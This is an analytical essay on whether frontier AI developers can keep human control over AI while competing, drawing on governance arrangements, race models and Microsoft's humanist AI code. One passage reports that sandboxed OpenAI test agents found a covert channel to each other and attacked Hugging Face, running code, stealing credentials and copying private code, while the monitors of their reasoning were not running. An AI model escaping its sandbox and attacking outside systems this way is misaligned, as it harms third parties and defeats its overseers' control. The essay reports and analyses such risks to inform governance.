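# Can Human Final Authority Over AI Survive Competition Among Frontier Developers?

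## What final human authority means and who is competing

Final human authority over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people keep the effective power to inspect, correct, pause or shut down AI systems, and to make the decisions that matter most. Many of the companies that build the most capable systems say they want this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in June 2026 that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that its rival Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Microsoft is drafting a "humanist" code for AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026).

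The same companies compete with one another, and control takes time. Testing a model, reading the results and fixing its faults before release all delay sales, so a rival that does less of this may reach customers first. AI systems also now do part of the work of building their successors. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company accepts, which leaves people with a great deal of machine-written code to check.

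### Authority over a model, inside a company and in society

People have authority over a model if it accepts correction and shutdown. Microsoft's draft code illustrates what this involves. It would prohibit systems from resisting interruption, pursuing unauthorized goals, avoiding oversight, or changing their behavior when they detect a test. Without the last rule, inspectors could learn little from tests, because a model might behave well only while being tested.

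Inside a company, authority means that named people can halt training or release. OpenAI's version is unusually explicit. When the company restructured its for-profit arm in 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions on which the state would not object. Under one condition, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the business can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum names Zico Kolter as the committee's first chair. It also says that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not the financial interests of stockholders.

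By contrast, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that would otherwise check them.

Authority in society, the least developed of the three, means that public institutions set the limits on AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for the world's population to set those limits democratically, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. The AI scholar Gary Marcus, cited by EconoTimes, complains that ordinary people still have little say over which potentially dangerous products companies release.

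Human authority can survive at one of these levels and fail at another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of some of its models. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, inside closed test environments called sandboxes. According to the public record assembled by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other found a channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, running code on its production servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. Human authority over the models had failed, but it survived at least in part inside the company. OpenAI was still able to pause some of its training and testing, which it did, and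 it restarted its largest training run on August 28.

A company can also have full authority over a model while the public has almost none. Mills reports that leading companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. Even if such a model did exactly what its makers told it, a handful of executives would decide whether to release it.

### Powers that nobody is in a position to use

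OpenAI's committee has real power to delay releases, at least when a finished model comes up for review. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Kolter as saying that the committee could request delays until the company had met certain conditions, though he declined to say whether it had ever had to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback.

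The attack on Hugging Face did not come up for review. It happened during internal testing, and the memorandum's most explicit power concerns releases. The committee's wider right to approve safety and security matters may cover testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

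Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard during those weeks. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have staff it has not announced. But even a committee with broad powers and its own staff cannot halt something that no one has reported to it, and the people who might have reported this did not yet understand what they were seeing.

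External oversight means checks on a developer by a body it does not control, such as an auditor, regulator or court. Such a committee does not qualify. As of September 2026, every member except Kolter also sat on the board of the business that the committee supervises. The California Attorney General is external, and OpenAI's nonprofit must notify that office before any material change to the committee's authority. Other external checks may follow. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models from across the industry.

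### The frontier developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, that means Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google close behind. Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok) and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, are further behind.

Frontier developers compete first for customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Anthropic also receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, but its lead is shrinking.

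Revenue alone does not pay for frontier models, so developers also compete for capital. Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the largest ever, brought in $107 billion including a private placement. Pejic thinks money often translates almost directly into model quality, and that OpenAI is now in a worse position than Anthropic to raise it, with far larger operating losses and no access yet to public markets.

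Most of the money goes toward computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, many times either company's yearly revenue. Google has an advantage because it designs its own chips and owns its data centers.

Staff are scarcer still. Fortune, which published Pejic's article, reported the same week that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. He reasons that a company that hears this five times "gets really sick of it". The contest is also over national standing, which brings in governments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

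Which developer is ahead depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many evaluations and found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on December 3, 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tie for first on a separate index from the research institute Epoch AI. Parekh gives the tied score as about 174. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, built a third test from tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it.

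Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index in October. That was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Parekh and Pejic, writing eight days apart, both called the contest a two-horse race, but Parekh named Anthropic and OpenAI as the contenders, while Pejic named Anthropic and Google.

The next group is only months behind. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had a score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure. The gap may be wider in particular fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defense skills. Raschka cautions that the comparison covers only public models, and developers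 may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Publishing them gives up the power to withdraw the model, because other people then have copies. A leading developer that keeps tight control over its own system therefore has perhaps three to six months before a comparable model is available without that control.

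### Promises, pacing and handover

Developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, no company had published such a framework before, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

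These policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "critical" level for skills in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to stop further development until adequate safeguards exist.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This is a unilateral commitment, one that a developer makes whatever its rivals do. A competitor clause makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do. A framework alone does not give outsiders the power to enforce either kind of commitment, and Anthropic calls its own policy "voluntary". Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on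 such frameworks, making some of what was optional legally required.

Pacing means slowing or timing AI development so that safeguards keep up, without necessarily stopping it. Siegler likened the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He conceded that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the share filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but the rest of its pacing plan has to cover the whole industry.

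Handover means passing decisions about society's future, not just single tasks, from people to AI systems. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish is doing a task, while one that settles how a country divides its wealth would be governing. Amodei drew roughly this line in November 2026, after rival executives had attacked the idea of handing society over to AI. The line may be hard to see in practice, since many delegated tasks could add up to a transfer of power that nobody chose. Altman has warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

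### The question

Suppose a developer can control its own AI system, with a model that accepts shutdown and managers who are able and willing to order it. The question is whether that developer can keep its place among rivals that insist on less control, and whether it will keep insisting on this much if it starts to fall behind. It could loosen its rules and stay in front, or keep them and drop out of contention. In either case, the most capable AI in the world would run without those rules.

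The companies themselves have immediate reason to worry about this. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI systems build better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Leads are also short. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's models slipped relative to the competition in the third quarter of 2026, so even the leading company has reason to think about what it would do if it fell behind.

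There are three main answers to whether human final authority can survive competition. The first is that a single developer can keep people in charge of its systems and stay competitive, whatever the others do. The second is that human authority can survive only with shared limits, because a developer that holds back alone will lose ground or give in, while one whose rivals must also hold back doesn't have to do either. The third is that competition, or the growing gap between what AI systems can do and what people can follow, will erode human authority even if every developer sincerely means to keep it.

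## How a race changes the choice between safety and speed

Each of the three answers depends on whether a developer that trusted its rivals to be careful would be careful too or would use the opening to get ahead. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which implies that they would try to get ahead. It cited a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies accepted that no lab can slow down alone, and quoted Altman as saying that pacing is "in everyone's interest". Both statements fit a prisoner's dilemma, but they fit equally well with a game in which developers would stop racing as soon as they trusted one another.

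### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. Each gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race. A developer that is careful while its rival races gets 0. These payoffs cover everything the developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its share of the harm from any disaster. The payoff for racing against a careful rival is not yet specified.

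Suppose racing while the rival is careful is worth 3, and let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Care then has an expected value of 4p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Care is better when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3, so even an entirely selfish developer should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a Stag Hunt. Both being careful and both racing are stable outcomes, and assurance that the other will be careful is enough to move the developers from racing to care.

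If racing alone is worth 5 instead, the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from being careful for every possible p. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each would race even if it were certain that the other would be careful, so promises and inspections don't help.

A penalty for racing does help. Suppose a penalty, such as fines or lost contracts, lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5. A developer then gets 3.5 from racing alone and 0.5 if both race. If p is the chance that the other developer is careful, the average payoff from racing is 3p + 0.5, and care is better once p exceeds 1/2.

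| Payoff to a developer that... | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| is careful | 4 | 0 |
| races, assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| races, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| races, prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where care is the better choice only if the rival is also careful, so each developer still needs some trust in the other. A penalty of 1 or less would have changed nothing, and one above 2 would have made care the better choice whatever the rival did.

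Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave the general version of this comparison in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Let p be the probability that the other developer is careful, and let the payoffs be a for mutual care, b for being careful alone, c for racing alone and d for mutual racing. Care is better when pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d. Raising p, a or b helps, as does lowering c or d. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers already penalize those companies for their failures.

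Rivals that meet repeatedly have another advantage, since each can later punish the other for racing. Askell and colleagues therefore thought one-shot games make the problem look harder than it is. They made an exception for very rapid progress, which could leave too little time to retaliate.

### How safe a leader can afford to be

The payoffs above are assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which a team's choice between safety and speed depends on how close the race is.

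In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

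A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model has three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's.

In a race between two teams with full information, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. If the laggard lets the leader win, the laggard can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard. To win, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its safety level is its chance of success, so winning is worth about s − Δ. The laggard gains by overtaking only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

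The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. The level cannot exceed 1, which means total safety. This matches the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

Suppose the teams' skills stay fixed, with the leader ahead by 0.3, and only their enmity changes, meaning how much they mind losing. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. With enmity of 0.3, the leader can be totally safe and the risk is 0.

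The rule is a best case, because whenever enmity is below 1, the same payoffs also allow a worse stable outcome, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the laggard takes no precautions, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has to keep its own safety at or below 0.3 to win, however low the enmity. The laggard can't do better by changing its own level, because it has no safety left to cut. So even when enmity is below 1, the leader needs some assurance that its rival won't be more reckless than the rival has reason to be. The size of a lead matters in practice too, since Anthropic's safety framework has a separate clause for when the company is in the lead.

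Leads vary by chance, so the overall risk is an average over all possible leads. When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution. In that case, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
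| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk in every row, and so do more teams. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. This is because only a low-skilled team takes risks under those conditions, and it is less likely to win against four others than against one.

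Complete ignorance is safest throughout the table, but at enmity 0.5 it's safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own, as the body of the paper acknowledges. The abstract therefore oversimplifies when it says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other.

Later work further weakens the warning about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning a race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. According to Emery-Xu's summary, public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals who know how advanced the others are compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. An external inspector who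 tells everyone how advanced each company is could therefore calm a race or intensify it.

### When the danger itself is a reason to stop

A developer that races also risks its own future. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when that risk is large enough to change a developer's best choice. In its model, two sides each choose whether to pause or to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if the AI causes doom, which happens with probability q. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is negative, and so worse than pausing, when q exceeds W/(W + D).

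The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below a certain threshold, and an assurance game when it is above. That threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a mutual pause could be stable.

That conclusion depends on how company leaders weigh the outcomes. One reader replied that a leader might think fast progress would let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large for that leader.

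*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone is part of every player's payoffs, so it cancels out when each player compares its options, and the choice depends on the fear of being second. With the LessWrong payoffs, this is true if the rival is going to build anyway, because the expected loss from doom is the same whether one side builds or two. If the rival has paused, the loss doesn't cancel, because doom can happen only if the first side builds. The cancellation would also fail if two racers were more dangerous than one.

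Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found the same gap between the two cases in a model of competing states. In their model, a state that pauses takes no risk, while one that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas imply two thresholds for equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take. Pausing is the best response to a pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it is the best response to racing only once losing control is about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

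States of unequal strength can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. More trust wouldn't help the leader, because it is right to distrust the laggard.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between companies rather than states, with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger from racing is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game. If it is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't.

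In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the danger is in the intermediate range. A leading firm that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make restraint irrational, although both firms would earn more by pacing together.

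When danger is low, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma in one respect, because the firms have no shared interest in an agreement. They also don't count losses to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. Faster safety research also favors pacing, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth.

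In the intermediate range, a firm that can hide its best models can build a lead before its rival responds, so pacing may break down if that delay is too long. Openness about internal progress therefore makes restraint easier here, in contrast to the 2013 result.

Another objection to the prisoner's dilemma is that it treats the rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes it more likely that opponents will race too. A developer that takes this response into account may find that racing isn't in its interest, even where the simple table implies that it is.

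### More racers, a bigger prize and safer technology

When more than two companies compete, each has less influence over the total danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work as well as people. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical number of companies, they all race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for each.

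Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons for racing. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving early improves its chance at a commercial prize. Gan asked how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Under a common rule for three labs, the month must remove 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. For a racing lab, it must remove about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

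In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. The probability would be 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially.

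These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The large share attributed to the contest results mostly from that choice. In this model, though, impatience and carelessness about others are too weak to produce such a fast race without a prize for coming first.

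Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also see what they publish.

Safety research can lead competitors to take more risks, which offsets some of its benefit. When Gan raised every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs raced faster, and the risk fell only from 75% to 53.6%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this response can even increase the total risk. In its model, states can deploy a powerful technology now, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait and learn. Making the most powerful version somewhat safer can raise the total risk by tempting a state to use it instead of the weaker one. Past a certain level of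 safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always lets the leader be safer, because the leader wins and the laggard only threatens to be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can actually deploy a dangerous system. A hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader has a reason to gamble, but it becomes more careful once it has caught up. A laggard that is very far behind, or that can accept losing, doesn't gamble.

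Some experimental evidence supports the worry that developers who fall behind will neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior and the volunteers' own early choices all contributed to unsafe development, which a taste for risk alone couldn't explain. Executives answer to shareholders and these volunteers didn't, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

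### Where the assumptions may fail

In most of these models, the race has one winner. Askell and colleagues already doubted this in 2019. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and AI development may be a race to stay ahead that never ends. Roussel and colleagues list the assumption of a single winner among the limits of their own model, since a state that loses might still build its own superintelligence. But Fudenberg and Koh's result shows that racing can happen without a finish line, and people could also lose influence slowly without one.

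If the loser's AI can still cause a catastrophe, the incentives may even improve. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, but its author conceded in the comments that without this assumption, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival does, if doom is likely enough.

In the models, developing AI safely also takes longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building it safely. Skipping the last and most demanding precautions probably does save time, but it is less obvious that skipping the first ones does. A company that releases a dangerous product can lose customers, reputation and lawsuits. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, OpenAI had to pause some of its training, so better monitoring of the tests might have saved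 it time. A race gives a company no reason to drop precautions that benefit it overall. But, as Askell and colleagues point out, customers can rarely tell how safe an AI system is, so the market may not reward a company for being careful.

The last assumption is that a disaster harms everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models behave in a race, using a game in which the harm falls only on the company that took the risk. Each unsafe choice raises that company's chance of losing everything it has earned, while its rival keeps its winnings. A developer in this position has a reason to be careful even if its rival races, because its own choices create the danger and its rival doesn't share the loss.

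The Hugging Face attack fits neither pattern, because much of the damage fell on a company outside the race between OpenAI and its closest rivals. Developers have the least reason to slow down when bystanders bear most of the harm. A law or contract that makes developers pay for that harm could change their minds.

### Facts that would tell the two games apart

The most useful thing to know is how much a developer gains by racing against careful rivals. If customers switch back as soon as a slower company catches up, racing alone is worth about 3. If an early lead brings in customers who stay, money for more chips, and AI that speeds up the next round of research, it could be worth 5. Leads over the best open-weight models last only a few months, but Anthropic's plan to have AI systems build better ones implies that even a short lead could grow. The difference matters because, in Gan's model,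 making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

The choice also depends on how likely developers think a disaster is and whether they believe their own restraint would prevent it. A chief executive who expects a 10% chance of disaster may still race if he thinks somebody else will build the same system three months later. Public statements about danger don't establish whether developers believe restraint would work. Their internal forecasts of what rivals would do after a pause would be better evidence.

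Third, an agreement to be careful depends on how quickly one developer could find out that another had broken it. The threat to resume racing can sustain the agreement if detection takes a few weeks, but a company that can keep a much stronger model secret for a year has more temptation to cheat, and its rivals would respond too late.

The clearest test would be to give a developer good evidence that its rivals are careful and see whether it slows down without the threat of a penalty. It would slow down in an assurance game but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma. The test would have to cover every serious competitor, because the companies may not all be playing the same game. Suppose one developer would be careful if it trusted the other, while the other gets 5 from racing alone. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too once it works this out.

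## The case that one developer can keep humans in charge alone

In the games above, a developer that was careful while its rival raced got a payoff of 0. People who think one developer can keep humans in charge by itself argue that this is too low, because a careful developer wins customers who want systems they can trust, avoids expensive accidents, and sets an example that rivals follow. If these benefits raised the payoff from care by more than 2, whatever the rival did, care would always be the better choice.

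Microsoft has made the most explicit attempt to prove that one developer can keep humans in charge alone. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed very advanced systems that mostly work in one domain and have limited freedom to act on their own, a more restricted goal than superintelligence in the usual sense.

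### What the humanist version leaves out

Suleyman argues that a system designed to keep getting smarter would keep changing, so its makers could never finish containing it and making it care enough about people not to harm them. Every other company and government would have to do the same. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met, in any lab or government, had a reassuring answer to this problem, so he would restrict what developers build, at least until somebody has one.

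A system built for one domain should be easier to control. A diagnostic system doesn't need to be able to write malware or move money. Inspectors can test it on cases with known answers, and a hospital can switch it off without stopping much else. But a narrow system can still be dangerous if its domain is, say, designing viruses. Suleyman claims only that domain-specific systems pose "less severe" problems of control.

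His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosing patients. It solved 85% of very hard published cases, while he put the limit for human doctors at about 20%. Doctors did better in a later study that let them use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the
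 system got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

These results make a good case for specialized products, but a weaker one for doing without general models. Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", which is software that directs other models, and those can be general. He also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, and such a companion has no obvious single domain.

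The limit on self-improvement is looser still. Suleyman's essay treats constantly improving systems as central to the danger. But he told Axios the same week that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help make better AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he found it difficult to decide when and how to let systems learn on their own. Microsoft is therefore still pursuing the method that its rivals hope will give them a decisive lead.

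Suleyman accepts that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. For example, he wants people to be able to direct models in language they understand, whereas the models compute with long columns of numbers that nobody can read. He also told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that Microsoft would be cautious about capabilities "not ready for primetime". He did not say in either interview how much capability he would give up, or how far behind Microsoft would have to fall before he reconsidered.

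Some technologists object to any slowdown. Albergotti cites a manifesto in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that slowing AI causes deaths. Delaying a good diagnostic system would harm patients. But a company that builds AI for a single domain could release the medical system without first learning to control a general one, which partly answers the objection.

### What Microsoft has built since

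Microsoft could not have tried this before 2025, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. When a new deal lifted those limits that year, Suleyman said his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

Microsoft's models have improved quickly. In June 2026 it presented MAI-Thinking-1, which testers preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). In October it announced MAI-Base-2, a large general model that had completed only the first stage of training. Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the equivalent model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training computation, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人* (2026).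 OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Seven more Microsoft models followed on November 17. MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The best evidence for specialization is MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a model for defending software, which beat GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. A narrow model can evidently beat a much more expensive general one in its specialty, though the comparison did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

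Meanwhile, on September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of rules for its models, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft would ban models from resisting shutdown or expanding their own goals. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that if a model hands work to other AI agents, those agents would have to follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Neither users nor the businesses deploying a model could override the code's red lines, which include a ban on helping with cyberattacks.

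The code would also count any violation as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). This matters because a model trained only to finish tasks may learn to break rules when that helps. If Microsoft enforces this standard in training, its models might fail at some tasks that a less scrupulous rival's models complete.

Nobody yet knows how much business that would cost, because Microsoft doesn't plan to use the finished code to guide its models until 2027. The models that did well in 2026 came before the code, so they are evidence that Microsoft can build competitive AI, but not that it can do so under these rules.

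Microsoft's emphasis has also shifted toward capability. In 2025 Suleyman said that capability should no longer be the most important measure, but according to the November 2026 announcement, the division's mission is to build the best models and keep customers "at the frontier of capability". Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency (Foley 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). He plans to build frontier models and then tune them for particular industries, so specialization comes after a general model exists. That may be good engineering, but it gives up much of the safety that Suleyman expected from narrow systems.

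### Whether customers pay for control

The commercial case is that businesses already want much of what safety researchers want. Albergotti argues that unpredictable models have slowed adoption because companies need people to supervise them wherever mistakes matter. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and wants AI in Office and Windows to do complex tasks without much custom engineering. He thinks its customers would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". A developer that could supply that reliability might earn more by being careful.

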